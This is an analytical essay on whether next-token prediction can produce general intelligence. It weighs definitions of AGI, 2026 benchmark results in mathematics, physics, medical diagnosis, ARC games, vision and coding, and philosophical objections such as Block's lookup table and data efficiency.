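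Goldfeder and colleagues also use the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the others when averaged equally over all possible problems. They conclude that definitions covering every computable task are not feasible. Legg and Hutter had answered a version of this argument in 2007, when they pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they give simple environments more weight.

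The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless because most descriptions of AGI are either circular or close to magic, imagining a power to solve any problem. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* quotes his expectation that we will probably always have devices that "exceed humans in some challenges and not in others". He exempts from this criticism *g*, the statistical factor that summarises how people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. He compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how a car moves. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about AI has largely ignored this older definition of general intelligence.

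The argument about next-token prediction only requires comparing the range of things that people and machines can do or learn to do. It doesn't require universal problem-solving or a single mechanism inside the head. People have a far wider range than a calculator or Deep Blue, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves describe people as able to learn "a wide range of incredible things". If a machine has similar breadth, we can ask how hard that breadth was to produce, whatever we call it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a concept of this sort, in which general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments and no single number can capture it. On that view, a system can be generally intelligent despite a few strange failures.

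A comparison of this kind won't always give a clear answer. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. That is a good reason not to treat intelligence as a single thing, but it is compatible with one system having a much wider range of abilities than another.

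### Human tasks and human bias

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do. But when critics say that it requires a body, they call this an anthropocentric bias and point out that we would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story finds this puzzling, since their definition was already anthropocentric. If controlling a body is one of the core cognitive abilities of humans, the alien may be intelligent without having general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it.

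They could answer that moving a body isn't a cognitive task. Morris and colleagues say so explicitly, counting only non-physical tasks and treating physical ability as a bonus. This would make the definition consistent, but the alien would then qualify because of how they had defined "cognitive", and the charge of bias would add nothing to the argument. A critic who defines the word differently, perhaps because controlling a hand takes a lot of prediction and planning, isn't necessarily biased.

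We can reasonably use human tasks to measure breadth without requiring a machine to perform them in the human way, just as we can compare a horse's speed with a runner's without requiring the horse to have two legs. The charge of bias is stronger against requiring the machine to work as humans do. A critic who accepted that a system could do the tasks but insisted that it must also have neurons to be generally intelligent would need a further argument.

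Another commenter, Will Conner, raises the same difficulty about autonomy. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues offer the oracle as a counterexample, but people who share Conner's view would deny that the oracle is *generally* intelligent, so the example won't persuade them. He also suspects that the alien example switches from "intelligence" to "general intelligence".

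### What each definition does to premise 3

Premise 3 is relatively easy to satisfy under Chen and colleagues' definition, which allows gaps in ability, doesn't require autonomy and sets no limit on training data. "Emerging AGI" is even easier to reach, since Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT that rating in 2023, but few people would call that level general intelligence without qualification. "Competent AGI" is harder, and how much harder depends on which tasks are included.

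The premise that next-token prediction can produce general intelligence is hard to satisfy under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, where a system missing one ability scores below 100%, and under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which no individual human meets. It is also hard to satisfy under Chollet's definition if pretraining counts fully as experience. Legg and Hutter's measure can't settle the premise, because it is a continuous scale with no point at which general intelligence begins.

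A definition of general intelligence that is easy to meet limits what the argument can show later. Premise 4 is that general intelligence is not hard to reach, and the term must mean the same thing there as in premise 3. If a system qualifies because it can answer questions well across many fields, its success is evidence that this kind of competence is easy to reach. It is much weaker evidence about a mind that learns from a few examples, remembers for years and chooses its own goals.

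## How current systems compare with people

A machine's test score shows how it compares with people only if we know how people do on the same test. The results from 2026 have very different kinds of human baseline. Microsoft had physicians work through the same kind of medical cases as its AI. A group of physicists estimated how long an expert would need for their test problems, but didn't have anyone take the test. For an open problem in mathematics, the baseline is that nobody had solved it. How far a result supports premise 3 therefore depends on its baseline as well as its score.

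### Open problems in mathematics

In September 2026, an AI system at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down in a finite time. The proof shows that it can. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few days earlier. Astra then turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

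*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists another problem that AI agents have solved, the "dying percolation conjecture". According to this conjecture, a grid whose links are randomly open or closed has no infinite connected cluster at the exact proportion of open links above which one appears. Some people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise. By late November, AI had also helped to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites the proof, which is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step.

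These results can be cheap. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Astra constructed a "non-sofic group", an object mathematicians had not known to exist, and that the tokens for its successful solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Progress has also been fast. As recently as June, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems.

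Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' achievement was to work out every step in full detail so quickly.

A system that solves a famous open problem succeeds where every expert who tried has failed, so the human baseline could hardly be higher. But people hear about the successes and not the failures, so they can't tell what share of problems a system can solve. The $2,000 estimate also leaves out failed attempts. According to eWeek, Marcus adds that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, which cancer research and military strategy lack.

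### Research calculations in physics

Chandra and colleagues tested a more ordinary kind of research, using 50 problems collected from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A solver couldn't guess the answers or, as far as the researchers knew, look them up.

One problem asks for the "Page time" of a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, in four dimensions. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. To solve the four-dimensional version, a physicist would have to find that paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that handles the points where the equations break down. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents existed, other experts would have needed several days.

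Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but after consulting the experts, they found the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46 right. Without web search, both systems got 46, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature. The only problem no system solved was to find an equation that produces a given curve.

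The human baseline is an estimate by Chandra and colleagues. They think a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but they don't think any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. The systems therefore clearly have more breadth than any individual. Depth is harder to compare, since each specialist could presumably have solved the problem they contributed, given enough care. The researchers also ran each system only once, so a difference of a few problems could be due to chance.

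Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because they apply known methods to new cases. A physicist also has to decide what is worth calculating, and replace a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is still interesting. In their experience, current agents are poor at both. When asked to propose new problems, the agents tend to focus on details that people find dull. The researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.

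Even a longer attempt costs little. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) gives agents whole research tasks instead of single calculations. At Astra's highest setting, the median attempt took about an hour and cost $15, but the slowest 5% took more than five hours.

### Diagnosis against physicians

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a harness that runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possibilities and settle on a diagnosis. The company's researchers reported in *Science* in October 2026 that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For comparison, Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians without reference materials were right 22% of the time, and those who could use textbooks and the internet were right 36% of the time.

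This is one of the few comparisons in which people did the task, but the physicians were at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, as Sizov (2026) notes on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The journal's cases are also much harder than most cases a doctor sees. On more typical emergency cases, the gap was smaller but still large, at 80% against 47%.

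Sizov also reports that much of the improvement in the system's accuracy came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel added a further gain. Microsoft tried models from several companies and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show whether patients would do better. An earlier study, also in *Science*, used real patients' cases from a Boston emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors when researchers graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission. The hospital had already treated these patients, so the study couldn't measure the effect on their health either.

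### Games without instructions

A system that has read most of the medical and physics literature might do well on those tests because it knows so much. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to remove that advantage. It consists of turn-based video games that come without instructions and require only basic knowledge of things such as objects and space. The player has to try actions to find out what they do, work out the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The designers used controlled tests with people to help set the difficulty. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games, though this doesn't necessarily mean that any one person solved them all.

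ARC Prize ran Astra with two different harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on its earlier work. The table gives Astra's score at four levels of reasoning effort and the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

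| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra generally cost less to run when it reasoned more, because it finished the games in fewer actions. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The number of actions measures how efficiently it explored, but excludes the computation between actions, which cost thousands of dollars over the whole test.

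Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that in another run, with reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Constantin also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

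Crediting the higher score to the harness alone would be misleading. The Provider Adapter lets the model keep its own earlier thoughts, as human players do without trying, but it doesn't supply the rules of the games or suggest moves. So 99.9% seems the fairer figure for a comparison with people. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same simple interface.

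ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the games measure how well a system adapts to new problems but leave out many other parts of human intelligence (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

### Questions that most people can answer

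Walsh also told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In November, researchers at Google published 544 candidates in *Humanity's First Exam*, a collection of prompts that most people should find easy. One requires counting how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

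The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4%.

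Some of this fall is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The same would be true of a person who was right 97% of the time, so the results don't show that models are unusually erratic. But a success rate that looks almost perfect may still be too low for a job that a system has to do thousands of times without supervision.

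Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and the failure looked absurd given the models' other abilities. The exam therefore samples known weak spots, and current models would probably do better on a random selection of easy questions. The results are good evidence that jagged ability persists, but they don't measure how common such failures are in everyday use.

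Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern with 24 models on 522 visual tasks. It traced 53% of failures to perception, such as missing a decisive detail or misjudging which way something was facing, 41% to errors in inferring what the picture doesn't show directly, and 5% to faulty abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so many of these weaknesses are shared across models rather than specific to one company's training.

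*HumanSightBench* (2026) breaks vision down into 21 abilities. Before the researchers added Astra, 16% of the items, and 62% of the counting items, were not solved by any of the eight models in any of three runs. Astra was the best model overall and came first outright in 11 of the abilities, but it was worse than a Chinese model, Qwen-3.8-Max, at perceiving colours.

### Software and computer work

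Programming tests used to give a precise specification and check whether the code worked. FrontierCode applies a stricter standard: whether the people who maintain a project would accept the change. More than 20 leading open-source developers wrote its tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The developers listed faults that would make them reject a change. A solution with any of those faults scores zero, and other solutions get points for quality.

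Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria in October. The best model, Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2. Cognition, which sells a programming agent, says that models struggle to infer what a user wants and to respect unstated constraints. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough programmer would fix both.

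We can't conclude that people would do twice as well, because the scores include no result for human programmers given the same prompts. The criteria are also stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project actually accepted, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the original. Some code that people wrote and others approved would therefore presumably lose points too.

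Scores also depend on how new the test is. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives Astra 89.9% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent does through typed commands, but 57.9% on version 4. Designers replace a test when models get close to a perfect score, so a low score on a new test mainly shows that its tasks are harder.

FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, has a clearer human baseline. Its researchers took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code that contained each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beat the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and Astra on 22. The models may have read some of the papers in pretraining, but remembering a paper's method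 would at best help them equal it. The agents were competing with specialists' finished research, so Opus 5.5's 58% success rate is more impressive than most of the higher scores above.

The AGI Society also lists OpenAI's figures for Astra on several tests of computer work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which an agent operates a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are well below 100%, but without human scores for comparison, they don't show whether an office worker would do better.

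Claims about speed also need checking. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completes tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure doesn't compare it with a person.

### The claims that AGI had arrived

When OpenAI released Astra, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He went further in an interview, saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both companies profit from enthusiasm about AI, and Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

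The AGI Society examined the evidence for their claims and found that neither statement included a definition, a test or a threshold. It also separated Astra's results from those of other systems. A different model had found the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof was relevant to what OpenAI could build but didn't count as Astra's work. Similarly, the results in mathematics, physics and medicine above show what AI systems could do in 2026, but no single system produced all of them.

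Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she didn't believe Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to support such a judgement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Marcus, by contrast, replied to Huang with a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had set out earlier. It has ten very different tasks, and they would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. People can dispute the choice of tasks, but a list like this makes it possible to show that a claim of AGI is wrong.

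### Which tasks "outperforms humans" covers

AI outperforms humans at many tasks, but which humans it is compared with varies by task. Of the comparisons here, only the one in mathematics supports a claim that AI outperforms everyone, because AI has solved problems that the world's best specialists had failed to solve. In the physics test, it roughly matched specialists in their own fields and had far greater breadth than any one of them. In diagnosis, it beat generalists working alone, and in the ARC games it beat the median tester.

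Each of these tasks has a definite problem, can be finished within hours or days, and has a clear test of success. Such tasks make up a large part of school exams and a smaller part of most jobs. They are also the easiest tasks for developers to reward automatically in reinforcement learning, so it isn't surprising that systems do best on them.

For other tasks, the statement fails for different reasons. The visual tests provide direct evidence that current models make mistakes on tasks most people find easy. For choosing research problems, the only evidence is the impressions of experts who work with agents. In software maintenance and office work, models fail often enough to need supervision, but nobody can say how much worse they are than people until people take the same tests.

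None of these results tests physical work. The AGI Society's list of proposed tests includes Steve Wozniak's, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Society also notes that some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence have not been directly tested on Astra. Its list mentions Waymo, whose self-driving cars can be compared with ordinary drivers by crash rate. But a specialised system's driving record, like a chess program's victories, can't supply the missing evidence about a language model.

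## Whether broad and fast performance establishes general intelligence

Current systems do well on a wide range of hard tasks, often faster than any person could. Chen and colleagues argue that this is good evidence of general intelligence because we judge other people's intelligence the same way, by what they say and which problems they solve. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads" when we make these judgments. Machines now converse and solve problems too, so Chen and colleagues conclude that we should also consider them intelligent.

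Johnson describes Chen and colleagues' evidence as three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers.

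Inferring general intelligence from broad and fast performance is an inference to the best explanation. A student who solves many unfamiliar problems could have been lucky or had help, but intelligence is usually the more likely explanation. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the argument derives from functionalism, which defines minds by what they do. But the inference doesn't depend on functionalism, just as a doctor can treat a fever as evidence of an infection without believing that an infection is a fever. The inference fails only if something else explains the machine's performance as well as intelligence does, or if general intelligence requires something that performance can't reveal.

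### A table of every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time a judge types a sentence, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

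In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues against the *Nature* comment with the example of a look-up table. A large enough table could do any cognitive task that a person can do at a keyboard, so it would largely meet the comment's definition, but Maudlin thinks nobody would call it intelligent.

One reply is that nobody could build the table. Block himself quotes an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a table could keep a conversation going:

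longest conversation = log₂(bits the table can store) / bits of conversation per second

At 200 words a minute and 5 bits per word, conversation carries about 16.7 bits per second, so the number of entries the table needs doubles almost 17 times every second. A table that filled the observable universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than any particle, would hold about 2⁶¹⁰ bits, enough for about 37 seconds of conversation (610/16.7). Signals also need time to cross the table, which cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could handle less than six seconds of conversation.

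This doesn't answer the conceptual point. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so Block's machine only needs to be logically possible. Success on new problems doesn't help either, because the imaginary table already contains an answer to every problem. Michael Pelczar holds in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that if a computer searching enormous spreadsheets replaced someone's brain and preserved all its inputs and outputs, the computer would have that person's beliefs. Most people find this consequence absurd, and anyone who rejects it should accept that performance alone can't define intelligence.

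But performance can be evidence of intelligence. Shieber (2006) proposes treating a conversation test as statistical rather than logical proof. No real system can be a table of this kind, so the table isn't an alternative explanation of how real systems perform.

Maudlin replies that the argument never depended on the size of the table, and that language models now prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. But the second claim assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

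His other argument is better. He compares judging intelligence to judging whether something in a shop is real fruit. A glance is normally enough, but not if we know that people have been making convincing imitations. Likewise, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should make us more cautious about treating its fluency as evidence of intelligence. But we can still investigate further. We can cut the fruit open, and researchers can examine a model's internal calculations or give it problems whose answers nobody could have supplied.

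Block denies that every machine merely displays its programmers' intelligence. In his view, a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had built it. A programmer had thought of every reply in his table. The AI system that produced the Navier–Stokes proof relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics, but nobody had thought of the proof before.

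### Parrots and new problems

A program without a complete table could still rely on a mixture of memory and tricks. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for key words, so a sentence about "my father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a program with a collection of such tricks and a modest number of stored conversations might converse as well as most people.

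The "stochastic parrot" objection is similar. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase in 2021 for a system that strings together pieces of language based on how they tend to combine, without any connection to meaning. Chen and colleagues discuss a version of the objection that also predicts such a system must fail on truly new problems. That prediction was wrong, since AI systems have solved problems that no expert had been able to solve.

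A defender of the objection could say that the solutions only *interpolate*, filling gaps between examples in the training data instead of going beyond them. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion among philosophers, includes a good reply. The distinction is clear with one variable, where if the training examples range from 0 to 10, then 5 is inside the range and 12 is outside it. But text has a huge number of variables. If a new example has 1,000 independent features and each has a 99% chance of being within the range of the training data, the chance that all 1,000 are within it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. In this sense, almost everything a model does with new text is extrapolation. Another commenter maintains that models only interpolate but adds that most human science does too, so neither view separates models from people.

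Researchers who study animals have to distinguish copying from problem solving too. Giorgio Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a distant ball to a target for a sugar reward. When tested alone, they rolled the closest ball instead. They had evidently learned something about the goal, since an exact copy would have used the distant ball. Tests of machines should likewise use tasks where copying and understanding lead to different behaviour. A familiar question doesn't do this, because either one could produce a fluent answer.

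### When we know the mechanism

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes. He argues that we don't fully understand how human minds work, but we built language models and know that they run on "statistical optimization of token prediction". In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, he argues, we would need evidence that the known mechanism couldn't fully account for what the system does.

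Token prediction is the training objective, though, not the calculation inside a trained model. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful".

Vannacci's standard would also rule out every machine, because a complete description of any machine's physical mechanism would account for everything it does. If neuroscientists someday explained every human action by the activity of neurons, the same reasoning would imply that people had never been intelligent. Explanations at different levels can be true together. Electrical currents explain why a chess program moved its queen, and so does the fact that a knight was attacking the queen.

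A second letter, by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, makes a more useful argument from mechanism. They point out that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, even when the photographs were new to them. This doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. If two processes differ, we should be able to find conditions in which their outputs differ.

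Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe one such case, in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. This is a weakness, because good judgement includes knowing when to doubt oneself. But it doesn't show that the models lack intelligence altogether, since people can be overconfident too.

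A difference in method doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence. Block imagines meeting Martians who trade with us and make films we enjoy, and then learning that their minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent for that reason. The wrong kind of process, such as looking up prepared answers, can disqualify a system, but a process isn't the wrong kind merely because it differs from ours.

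### Tests that assume a human test-taker

Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that tests designed for people have hidden assumptions, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen many of the earlier problems.

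Another assumption is that someone with one skill probably has similar skills. In 2025, researchers at Apple tested models on word problems with irrelevant details added. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. All the models did substantially worse on these versions than on the original problems. Humanity's First Exam found a smaller gap of this kind in models from late 2026.

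This weakens one step in the argument from human behaviour. Chen and colleagues say we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we now have for language models. But we need little evidence about an individual because we already know a lot about people in general. If someone explains a legal contract well, we can safely assume that they can also count chairs. We can't safely assume this about a machine, so we have to test more of its abilities directly.

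*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, allows that a generally intelligent system may have a few strange failures. It also warns against inferring too much from successes. For example, a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities, even if such scores predict other abilities in people.

The case for premise 3 therefore depends on how many kinds of task researchers have tested directly. They have tested a great many in text, mathematics and code. The case is weaker for visual tasks and for work that takes months.

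### Data, and learning after training

Children learn from far fewer words than language models do. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour and so takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as many. The essay considers three explanations for the gap.

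- **Evolution did the pretraining.** The human genome holds at most about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have stored a trained network in the genome, though it may have found very good rules for learning.
- **Children also see and hear.** Counting everything from the senses raises the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this data and are just as intelligent.
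- **Larger models need less data.** This is true, but it can't close the gap.

The scaling formula shows why. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation between weights (N) and data (D) in the best way, the two reducible parts of the loss satisfy

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

With the refitted values of α and β (0.3473 and 0.3672), the part of the loss due to limited model size is about 1.06 times the part due to limited data. An infinitely large model would eliminate the first part, so it could reach the same loss with the second part 2.06 times as large. That would take about one-seventh as much data, since 2.06^(1/0.3672) is about 7. The essay's figure, based on the original constants, is about one-tenth. Either way, people must learn by some method that this formula doesn't describe.

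A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* thinks brains learn from much less data than current networks do, but concedes that the comparison is hard to make precisely.

It is also unclear how much the gap matters. Chen and colleagues' example of the chess master who learned slowly suggests that it matters little for skills a system already has, but it can matter a great deal for new ones. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. According to the essay, developers still collect examples and scoring rules from at least hundreds of experts for each new skill they want a model to learn. This fits Sutskever's view that models generalise much worse than people. Inefficient training can still be profitable because developers train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions, but this doesn't make the model a better learner.

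A related objection is that a model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can learn from examples in its prompt, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless the surrounding software saves it. In a comment on Daily Nous, David Duffy compares this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think people with such deficits lack general intelligence. But people with severe amnesia usually need help to live and work, so the comparison also shows how serious the limitation is.

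*Continual learning* means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. Astra's 2026 results in the ARC games show that a system can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment without changing its weights, if the harness preserves its reasoning. The games don't test whether the system could improve at a job over a year, as a new employee would. Saved notes might be enough for facts and procedures, but they seem less promising for skills that people learn through practice and can't easily describe.

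### Goals and bodies

Mitchell argues that language models passively predict tokens, while people seek information out of curiosity, intervene in the world to see what happens, and care about the results. The description of passive prediction fits a base model fairly well, but an agent built on one chooses actions and observes their effects, at least inside a computer.

Chen and colleagues concede that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. This is a problem if general intelligence requires forming new goals, as Will Conner suspects. Agents already set subgoals, such as finding the cause of a crash before repairing it. Whether general intelligence also requires choosing one's ultimate goals depends on how we define it. Many employees pursue goals that someone else set, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it.

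Gilestro therefore distinguishes between the base model and the system built around it. He makes his strongest claims about systems with tools, memory and feedback, and says very little about base models. A commenter on Leiter Reports doubts that there is any definite thing that could be intelligent, since only convention separates one model or conversation from another. Specifying the weights and the harness is enough for testing, but identifying what is intelligent becomes harder if intelligence requires a lasting individual with goals of its own.

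Chen and colleagues answer the demand that a general intelligence have a body by citing Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner objects that Hawking had a body and acted autonomously. Hawking had also spent his childhood moving around and handling things, so his case shows that a mind can keep its intelligence with very little movement but leaves open whether one could develop without a body.

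Language models test that second claim. They have learned a great deal from text, including people's reports of what happened when they acted. But people seldom write some things down. A contributor to Leiter Reports says legal scholars find that models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because judges' written opinions leave out some of their real reasons. Another contributor cites a test in which the economist Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random. One reply is that developers had added vision to language models as a separate component, and that better training should fix such errors. Later models still make visual errors, which suggests that the problem has lasted but doesn't show that solving it requires a body.

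Robots provide more direct evidence. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended physical work. How much this counts against premise 3 depends on whether the definition of general intelligence includes physical skill.

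### A fast mind and a better mind

In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of experience. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

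Speed allows more attempts, and as with pass@k, more attempts make at least one success more likely. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt will succeed at least once in a thousand attempts about 63% of the time. But if the chance is practically zero, as it would be for the dog, more attempts don't help.

How much of the AI results could speed and repetition explain?

The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest candidate. The agents started from an existing human proof, and the proof checker rejected their mistakes, so enough competent people could presumably have done the same work more slowly.

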